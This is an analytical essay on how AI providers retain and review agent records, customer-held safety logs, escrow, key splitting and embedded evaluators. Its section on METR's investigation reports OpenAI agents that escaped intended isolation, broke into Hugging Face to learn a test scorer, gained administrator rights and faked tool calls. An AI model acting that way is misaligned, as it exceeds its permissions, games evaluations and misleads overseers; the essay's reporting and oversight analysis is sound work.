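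The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Exempt customers lose protection against the misuse of stolen credentials, which Anthropic gave as a reason for the rule. Thieves can steal credentials even from a large bank that Anthropic may reasonably think is unlikely to launch a cyberattack itself.

### OpenAI's Safety Retention

Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI can withdraw Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for particular models if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It must tell the customer in writing beforehand. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as potentially violating its usage policies or the customer's agreement, and let employees read it. Retention of the customer's other content doesn't change.

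OpenAI can start Safety Retention only if it has a concern about severe risk, but once it has started, employees can read content flagged for any potential violation, including minor ones. OpenAI's description doesn't set an end date for Safety Retention.

Advance notice is fair to an innocent customer, but it also warns a guilty one to stop or move elsewhere. It probably works best when the customer is a platform and the suspect is one of its users. Safety Retention also seems poorly suited to attacks spread over many requests. Because OpenAI keeps only flagged content, it could discard harmless-looking questions that would have helped reveal the attack.

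Anthropic's rule can reveal a threat nobody suspected, but it covers many innocent customers. OpenAI's affects fewer people but depends on something else raising suspicion first.

### What the reviews have found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish regular reports on misuse. Each company counts different things, so the figures can't be added together or used to rank the companies.

| Company | Period or report | Figure | What it counts |
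|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 | Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity and studied in detail |
| Anthropic | Ten days in 2026 | 5,380 | Fraudulent accounts linked to Moonshot |
| OpenAI | February 2024 to October 2025 | Over 40 | Networks disrupted and publicly reported |
| OpenAI | October 2026 report | 2 | Influence campaigns |
| Google | May 2026 report | "Thousands" | Repetitive prompts from one hacking group |

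The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned in that period, chosen because it had enough detail to analyse them. About two thirds of the 832 used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-speaking spy operation that targeted more than 20 organisations. The largest campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. That would be about 860 exchanges per account per day, so these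 accounts were probably much easier to spot than Moonshot's.

Only one case in the report, another attempt to copy Claude, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work well, that attackers avoided those models, or that Anthropic missed other cases. The report therefore isn't enough to determine whether the Covered Models rule was necessary.

OpenAI's October 2026 report describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used seven fake journalists. The Iranian campaign published nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

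The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws and test ways to exploit them. It also reports that attackers registered accounts automatically and rotated between them. The November edition (2026) covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Google's Gemini, and reports growing use of autonomous groups of agents.

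Providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that its examples are notable rather than typical. The published cases also don't show what the reviews missed. Some discoveries depend on outsiders. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several companies' models in one operation, so each provider may see only part of it.

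Failures inside a company can be just as hard for outsiders to see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted eleven months. The public learned of it from Anthropic's own risk report.

Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by checking how many of the cases reported by outsiders they had already found. Readers would learn more from that figure than from another list of successes. Suppose a provider finds 100 malicious networks in a year, and partners independently report 20, of which the provider had already found 12, or 60%. If the partners' cases are typical, there were about 167 networks in total, and the provider missed about 67. The real number would be higher if the best-hidden networks escaped both the provider and its partners.

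### Surveillance, mistakes and conflicts of interest

The strongest privacy complaint is that providers scan everyone's work to find a few criminals. With agents, that work can include whole codebases and inboxes. Anthropic replies that software does most of the checking, that few employees can open a conversation, and that it won't use data kept under the Covered Models rule for anything unrelated to safety. These limits reduce the harm from review, but someone could still steal the stored text.

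Even an accurate system for detecting misuse can flag mostly innocent accounts when few accounts are malicious. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and a system flags 90% of those but only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. Banning all the flagged accounts automatically would be unfair to the innocent customers, but having a person check them would expose those customers' private work to the reviewer.

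Human reviewers can also struggle to judge intent. In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application involving research to give the chikungunya virus new or stronger abilities, intended for a military institute. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters that it didn't know whether the research was meant for a weapon. The people in the company's five biology cases were working scientists, and it did not claim that they meant harm.

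A ban also may not stop the misuse. The same report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finished system ran on locally installed models, so closing his account didn't affect it.

The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the service, writes the rules and decides who broke them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objects that Anthropic alone sets the limits of acceptable risk, without any real public governance. Some enforcement protects the provider's business. When Anthropic bans accounts for copying Claude, it stops a competitor as well as a possible danger. Strict enforcement can also drive away paying customers, which gives the provider a reason to be lenient.

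In Anthropic's defence, the Covered Models rule made its best products harder to sell, so the company probably didn't adopt it for commercial advantage. Also, only the provider sees requests from all its customers, so neither the engineering firm nor its platform could have noticed a pattern across 5,380 unrelated accounts.

There is good evidence for comparing activity across requests and accounts, particularly to detect stolen credentials. The evidence on who should store the text and read flagged conversations is weaker. Anthropic hasn't shown that its own employees need to store or read conversations for every customer, and its later exemptions suggest that they don't. Providers that store and review conversations themselves should publish how many their employees open, how many flags are wrong and how many appeals succeed.

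## Records kept by the customer and scanned by the provider

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, respectively. Both schemes let a business store its own agent records while the provider's software searches them for misuse. The companies wanted to catch misuse that is visible only across many requests, without holding 30 days of text from customers used to zero data retention (ZDR).

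### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose the engineering firm's platform uses OpenAI's models under ZDR with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI requires the platform to set up storage that the platform controls. The platform then sends a request containing the workshop manager's email, and the model replies as usual.

OpenAI's systems next save the exchange if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide. The systems encrypt the prompt and reply and write them to the platform's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, set to expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy of the record.

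OpenAI's software can then examine related exchanges together. If it finds a risk, the platform gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity level. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The platform's staff investigate using their own systems and can send OpenAI relevant material if they want to appeal.

This isn't a complete log because OpenAI saves only some exchanges. If an attacker asks three questions that each look harmless, and the sampling policy keeps a random tenth of such requests, the chance of keeping all three is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of keeping at least two is under 3%. An attacker who sends 100 requests would leave about ten in the sample, so sampling works better against long campaigns. OpenAI could improve these chances by sampling whole sessions or by also saving requests that its classifiers flag as mildly suspicious.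 Neither its announcement nor Convective gives the sampling rate.

OpenAI also has a version called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", in which the records stay on OpenAI's infrastructure. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ordinary ZDR for a particular customer and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs instead. Employees can't review the logs unless the law requires it. Private Retention doesn't depend on a concern about severe risk, whereas Safety Retention does and also lets employees read flagged content.

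In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content stored on its infrastructure. The exception for legally required review seems to conflict with this, because OpenAI couldn't do such a review without the customer's key. OpenAI's data documentation describes the logs as encrypted but doesn't specify who holds the key, and refers readers to a technical white paper for more detail.

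### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the platform used Claude Fable 5.2 under Anthropic's scheme, the model would still read the prompt and reply, and a record that Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data" would go to the platform's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the platform's staff, who investigate them. Anthropic says the scheme requires no review by its own employees.

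Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could truthfully say it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards while leaving Anthropic's human review on.

| | OpenAI, ZDR version | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of records | Customer's cloud storage | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's cloud storage |
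| Exchanges saved | Referred by a classifier or sampled | Flagged or sampled | Apparently all traffic in the window |
| Key holder | Customer and OpenAI, if the customer adds a key | Customer, under the August plan | Customer |
| Software that reads them | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| What the provider's staff learn | Category and severity | Category and severity | Unclear |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer | Customer |

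The biggest open question about Anthropic's scheme is what Anthropic itself learns from a flag. Its announcement doesn't mention any signal to the company, but without one it would have no obvious reason to suspend a dangerous account. Anthropic also doesn't explain how its two-year exception for flagged content fits with a scheme that sends flags to the customer.

Some agents can't use Anthropic's scheme. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, doesn't run sessions under it or for any customer that turns off Anthropic's human review. Anthropic's batch processing service also doesn't accept new requests under the scheme. To use it, a company that built its agent on Managed Agents would have to rebuild the agent to run its loop elsewhere. OpenAI's hosted agents aren't eligible for ZDR or Private Retention either.

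In both schemes, the "customer" is the account holder. If the engineering firm rents its agent from a platform that holds the account, the platform stores the workshop manager's email and its staff receive any alert. Neither announcement includes a promise to tell the firm.

### What a customer's key controls

A customer who manages the encryption key can stop the provider's software from reading stored records, but the software can scan those records only while it can decrypt them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy* points out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Convective notes that OpenAI's promise covers "personnel" and that automated systems still process the content.

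A law firm can use its own encryption key to protect its files from a curious employee at the provider, but the key doesn't satisfy a client contract that forbids any outside company from analysing them. The model also has to read every prompt to answer it, so the key protects only what is stored afterwards.

OpenAI's scheme lets the customer add a second key. Convective explains that OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt a record. It isn't clear from this whether the customer's key alone can. If decryption takes both keys, the platform would hold records it couldn't read without OpenAI's help, and it would still need its own log to investigate an alert.

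The customer's cloud audit log can show that Anthropic asked to unlock data, but not what its systems did with the text. Anthropic warns that a customer can't remove or replace a key after attaching it, and that Anthropic can preserve some data outside the key's protection. On Anthropic's strongest models, using such a key turns off structured outputs, which developers use to make tool calls follow an exact format.

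### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it. Anyone who controls the computer's operating system can then normally read the data in memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

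The customer also needs evidence that the right program is running there, which remote attestation provides. When the program starts, the chip calculates a hash of its code and signs the hash with a secret key tied to the manufacturer. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer has approved. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the service releases the decryption key to the program. Changing even one character of the code changes the hash, so the service would refuse to release the key.

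sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a system along these lines that Google built for its voice-recording app. Phones upload encrypted data, and a language model summarises it inside protected hardware. The decryption key goes only to approved programs that pass attestation. Google publishes the server code in a log that reveals tampering, so outsiders can check what the approved programs do.

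WhatsApp's system for AI features has a similar safeguard. Cloudflare, a separate company, keeps a log of the signed software that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, uses, according to NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy that audited the system. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* requires the system to "fail closed", meaning that it receives no data if someone tampers with its protections.

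Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A scanner limited to 20 categories and five severity levels has 100 possible alerts, so each alert can carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. This would stop the scanner from leaking an email word for word. But if one category were "discusses a merger", a single alert from a bank could still reveal a very valuable secret. Customers would therefore need to know the list of categories as well as the hash.

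The hardware can also have flaws, and auditors may not look for them. Ten NCC Group (2025) consultants spent 100 person-days auditing Google's Private AI Compute, but the audit's scope excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. Ordinary maintenance is another weak point. sysdesign-wiki's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) quotes Meta's warning that the tools engineers use to find faults could accidentally leak messages.

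Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned confidential computing or attestation when it announced its scheme, but OpenAI is clearly interested in both. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

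Updates are difficult because each new version of a classifier has a new hash. If customers must approve every version, they may delay an urgent fix. If approval is automatic, the provider could change what the scanner looks for without anyone outside noticing. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that OpenAI's design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

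### When the customer is honest

Anthropic's scheme seems well suited to cases where a thief steals the platform's API key and uses it to plan attacks. Its software looks for unusual behaviour across the window and alerts the platform's staff, who can quickly check whether the activity came from their own users and cancel the key. OpenAI would also receive a signal, so it could act if the staff were asleep.

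The protection is weaker if the thief has an administrator's account and can dismiss the alerts. It is also weaker if the thief uses keys from ten companies, because each company's storage then holds only part of the attack. Anthropic says effective detection requires comparing accounts, but it doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software can compare records across customers' storage.

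In principle, Anthropic's scheme handles false alarms better for customers. The customer's staff can read the conversation, see, for example, that a security engineer was doing her job, and close the case without showing Anthropic anything. Under OpenAI's scheme, OpenAI may already have acted on a category and severity level. The customer can appeal, but may have to hand over some of the content it chose ZDR to protect. A law firm might need its client's consent to do that.

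The customer's staff also have to check the runs that the scanner flags. If a fleet of agents makes 10,000 runs a day and the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff will have ten false alarms a day, which would take five hours to check at half an hour each. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

The provider also loses a way to learn from its mistakes. When its employees read flagged conversations, they find out which flags were wrong and can improve the classifier. If only customers know which flags were wrong, the provider depends on their reports to improve the classifier and to publish a reliable error rate.

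### When the customer is the suspect

Anthropic's scheme sends warnings of misuse to the customer, even when the customer is the one misusing the model. This is less of a problem at a large bank, where the likely offender is one employee and the warning goes to a security team that wants to catch that person. It would be a serious problem at a company set up to commit fraud. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks customers before admitting them.

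OpenAI is in a better position here because it receives a signal the customer can't suppress. But it can't see the evidence behind the signal, and a dishonest customer could appeal with a misleading selection of messages. OpenAI could then move the customer to Safety Retention, but probably too late to recover much of what the customer had already sent.

The customer could also destroy the evidence. Convective says OpenAI's customers must not set storage rules that delete records before 30 days, but the customer owns the storage account. OpenAI could tell from its index that a record was missing, but it couldn't recover the text. A cloud provider's storage lock, which prevents even the owner from deleting a file early, would be a stronger safeguard if AI providers required one.

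Withdrawing the key has much the same effect, because the provider's software can no longer read the records. The provider can respond by cutting off the customer's access to the model. This gives a company that depends on the model a strong reason to leave the key in place, but a criminal who has already finished an attack has much less to lose.

### What customers pay

Anthropic doesn't charge for its scheme, but customers who store the records pay their cloud provider for storage, writes, reads and moving data out (egress). For a fleet doing 10,000 runs of 200 steps a day, the cost depends mainly on whether records contain the full prompt and how often the scanner reads them. The table uses the AWS prices given earlier, a 30-day window and one file per model request. It leaves out the small charge for each read request.

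| Monthly cost | New text only | Full prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $8 | $830 |
| Writes | $300 | $300 |
| Egress, if the scanner reads each record once | $32 | $3,300 |
| Egress, if it reads each record daily for 30 days | $970 | $98,000 |

Egress could cost nothing if the scanner runs in the same cloud region as the records. Customers should therefore ask before signing up where the scanner runs and how often it rereads the window. OpenAI's scheme would usually cost less because it saves only some exchanges. For the engineering firm, with 20 ten-step tasks each working day, one full read of every prompt would bring the total to about four cents a month.

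### Who can use the schemes, and why they want them

OpenAI began introducing its scheme in phases on 22 September, according to Convective, and by late November its documentation listed both the ZDR version and Private Retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic also promised a phased introduction, with broad availability in the autumn. By early December its API documentation described the scheme as open to eligible organisations, but the request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying doesn't guarantee access.

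Customers wanted the schemes mainly for the reasons that had made the 30-day rule unpopular, especially the limits on who may see their records. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," Wells Fargo said in a statement that Anthropic published. Another customer said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously couldn't.

Anthropic developed its scheme with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. Such companies already have security teams, cloud accounts and people who manage encryption keys. The engineering firm has none of these, so it would probably have to join through its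 platform. Anthropic says it is still working on support for products that serve eligible customers.

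## Custody and inspection by independent third parties

Under the schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, the customer owns the storage, so a dishonest customer could destroy the evidence against it. Escrow would prevent this by giving a copy of the records to an independent party, which would release it only under conditions agreed beforehand. The outsiders who examined records at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 instead went to the companies and read records that stayed there.

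### How escrow would work

Suppose the engineering firm and its platform agree to put the records of all agent purchases in escrow. Their contract with the escrow company specifies what the platform must deposit and how soon. When the agent finishes the drill-bit order, the platform encrypts the transcript and uploads it. The escrow company returns a dated receipt, keeps the file for two years and then deletes it. The deposit deadline needs to be short because, if the platform had a week, it could edit the transcript after learning that 500 drill bits had arrived instead of 50.

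The firm requests the record from the escrow company in writing. The platform has, say, ten days to object, and an arbitrator named in the contract rules on any objection. The escrow company should release only the record of the disputed order, since other deposits may contain other employees' email.

The merchant isn't a party to this contract, so it couldn't ask for the record unless the contract gave it that right. Neither could a job applicant whom an agent had rejected. If anyone could demand a release, the escrow company would have to hand out private correspondence. A reasonable compromise would let outsiders apply to the arbitrator for the record if they had some evidence that the agent had harmed them.

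The escrow company can't read encrypted deposits, so it wouldn't notice if the platform uploaded useless files. An auditor could open a random sample with the firm's permission. If 5% of the deposits were unreadable, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. Checking that the files are readable wouldn't show whether the transcripts are true.

The platform would probably pay the escrow company's fees and pass them on to its customers. The contract also has to specify who pays if the escrow company loses or leaks a record. Escrow companies usually cap their liability, and a cap of one year's fees would do little to compensate someone whose private email had leaked.

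Software escrow already works much like third-party custody of agent records. A software vendor deposits its source code with an independent company, and the customer gets the code if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An agreement typically costs between several hundred and several thousand dollars a year, and customers rarely need the code. Some deposits turn out to be incomplete or out of date, so escrow companies sell testing as an extra. Deciding when to release the code is simpler than it would be for agent records, because a bankruptcy is easy to establish, while the parties to an agent dispute may disagree about whether anything went wrong.

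Trade repositories are a compulsory form of escrow. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required financial firms to report their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency) to these central databases, which regulators can search. In the EU, both sides of a contract normally have to report it, so regulators can compare the two accounts. The firms pay the repositories' fees. Central storage didn't guarantee prompt access. In 2016 the EU's markets regulator fined one repository €64,000 after regulators' wait for data had grown from two days to 62. Repositories have collected billions of reports because the law requires firms to submit them, and a voluntary escrow service for agent records couldn't count on the same participation.

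### Depositing only a receipt

The platform could keep the transcript and send a neutral service only its hash. The service adds the hash to a list that nobody can edit unnoticed and returns a signed, dated receipt. The receipt lets outsiders check whether the platform has changed the transcript since that date.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose this kind of service for AI agents, which they call a "transparency log". In their design, an auditing service signs each record and registers it before the record leaves the system where the agent ran. They allow one company to run both the agent and the recorder because this is simpler, but warn that the recorder could then collude with the agent. They propose either an independent recorder or registration with the neutral log to address this. Registration is optional, and auditors can decide how strong the evidence needs to be.

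Receipts take very little storage. A hash is usually 32 bytes, so a fleet making 10,000 runs a day would add about 117 MB a year. A thief who broke into the service would get no correspondence. But a hash can't be used to restore a deleted transcript, and the service would have no record of a task that the platform never registered. A dishonest platform could also register two transcripts for the same task, one with an order for 50 drill bits and one for 500, and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the service could require a task number and accept only one final transcript for each.

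### Splitting the key

If full transcripts are in escrow, the parties can divide the encryption key so that nobody can open a record alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a 2-of-3 version, software treats the key as the starting height of a straight line and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two of the three holders can combine their points to draw the line and recover the key.

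In a toy example, the key is 6. The software picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates 6 + 5*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 11, 16 and 21. It keeps only the remainders after division by 17, so the shares are 11 for the engineering firm, 16 for the platform and 4 for the arbitrator.

If the platform refuses to cooperate, the firm and the arbitrator can recover the key by combining their shares. The difference is 4 − 11 = −7, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Their points are two steps apart, so the slope is 10/2 = 5. Going back one step from the firm's share gives the key, 11 − 5 = 6. The firm's share alone reveals nothing about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys fits it with some slope. Real systems use the same arithmetic with a much larger number than 17.

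If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, at least two shares survive 99.3% of the time, compared with 95% for a key held by one party. Theft also becomes harder. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting each share, the chance of getting at least two shares is about 0.12%.

These figures assume that the holders act independently, but the firm and the platform might both want to hide an order that harmed the merchant. If they withheld their shares, the arbitrator couldn't open the record alone. A second share for the arbitrator would solve this, but it would also let the arbitrator read everything without asking anyone. Giving shares to people on opposite sides of the most likely disputes would be better. Each task also needs its own key, because otherwise opening one record would open them all.

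### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

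The investigators had a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

OpenAI's selection of the records affected what the investigators could learn. For their first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including duplicates, from agents that had used the board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They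 concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and they revised their report substantially.

The records also had faults that better access couldn't fix. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained tool calls that agents had faked, though the ones the investigators found were all small tests. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the board much, but couldn't rule it out.

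If OpenAI had registered hashes of the messages with a neutral receipt service each day, the investigators could have checked whether any messages had changed before the 20th. Receipts wouldn't have exposed the faked tool calls, because those entries were already false when the system recorded them.

Reading the records cost far more than storing them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

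OpenAI also set the dates and agreed to only seven questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wanted full investigations to examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, but the agreement with OpenAI covered neither subject. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

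### Terms for embedded evaluators

After the investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

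Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

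These terms are much better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. They saw only the company's internal report, not the underlying records. Anthropic made no redactions in that case.

The first major assessment after the October announcement allowed much broader redactions than the few narrow categories Anthropic had described. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss,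 so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it studies | What it can examine |
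|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and behaviour flagged by monitors |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the run's transcripts, saved model versions and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests, many past transcripts and unedited model reasoning |
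| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part.

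OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays before publication. Apollo Research says an unfavourable finding isn't enough to justify a redaction. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to examine. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors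 but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

### Should a neutral party hold a copy?

The main argument for escrow is that a party under suspicion shouldn't hold the only copy of the evidence. Inspectors can question staff and see how a company's systems fit together, which an escrow company holding encrypted files can't do. But inspectors can't examine records the company has deleted, and the company can end their access. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic could also stop making escrow deposits, but it couldn't delete the earlier ones.

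Escrow would also put many companies' records in one place. If 1,000 companies each had a 1% chance of a breach in a year, about ten would suffer one. An escrow service with the same 1% risk would expose all 1,000 at once or, far more often, none. That adds another ten expected exposures a year, doubling the total, because the companies still keep their own copies. The service would also attract more capable thieves, though splitting the decryption keys would reduce the danger from a stolen deposit. Inspectors are targets as well. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

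An escrow company would spend far more on staff than on storage. With 1,000 customers and $2 million in annual staff costs, it would need to charge each customer about $2,000 a year, while storing the engineering firm's text costs less than a cent a month. Investigators would also have to pay for reading the records.

The escrow company's legal position would be uncertain. A court might order it to hand over records even if the contract's release conditions weren't met. Under European data protection law, it would probably be a processor if it only stored files, but might become a controller if it decided for itself who could read them. A valid request to delete someone's personal data would also apply to the escrow copy.

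An escrow company that depends on depositors' fees has a reason to resist releasing records that could hurt those depositors. Refusing payment reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, yet Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A neutral holder would be less dependent on the companies it serves if it had a compulsory levy to fund it and a public supervisor to oversee it, as many financial bodies do.

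Escrow is most useful where no outsider has an independent record, as is often the case with an AI company's internal tests. OpenAI controlled which transcripts investigators saw, which is a good reason to deposit those logs elsewhere. In an ordinary purchase, the merchant already has a record of the order. For its drill bit orders, the engineering firm could reasonably pay for receipts, which would cost almost nothing, but full escrow at $2,000 a year would be hard to justify.

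## What users can see, export and delete

Outside evaluators can negotiate for access to agent records, but ordinary users depend on a product's settings and on data protection law. The settings let users reread, download and delete a conversation. They work less well for material that comes mostly from agents, such as the web pages an agent read and the cookies in its browser.

### ChatGPT agent and the 90-day rule

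ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn, did tasks in a browser on OpenAI's servers and took screenshots so that the model could see each page. Old histories may still exist. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, chats, browsing history and screenshots stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. OpenAI removes deleted chats and their screenshots from its systems within 90 days. For ordinary chats, the limit is normally 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

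Both periods start when the user deletes the chat. If a user deleted a January screenshot on 1 June, OpenAI could still have it until 30 August. A limited number of employees and contractors may open agent content to investigate abuse, handle legal matters or help a user who has contacted support. They may also use it to improve OpenAI's models unless the user has opted out.

Users could keep some things out of the record, because the agent paused when a website asked for a password and took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. The browser kept cookies, the small files that keep someone signed in, until the user cleared them in a separate setting. A user who deleted only the chat could have left the agent signed in to the website.

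AIChief's *OpenAI may retain Operator data for 90 days* reports that OpenAI chose the longer, 90-day period for Operator, the agent's predecessor, to allow time to review possible abuse. Some delay in deletion makes sense, because a fraudster could otherwise destroy the evidence as soon as the agent finished. Ninety days would also have covered the 72 days Anthropic took to find the false police tip.

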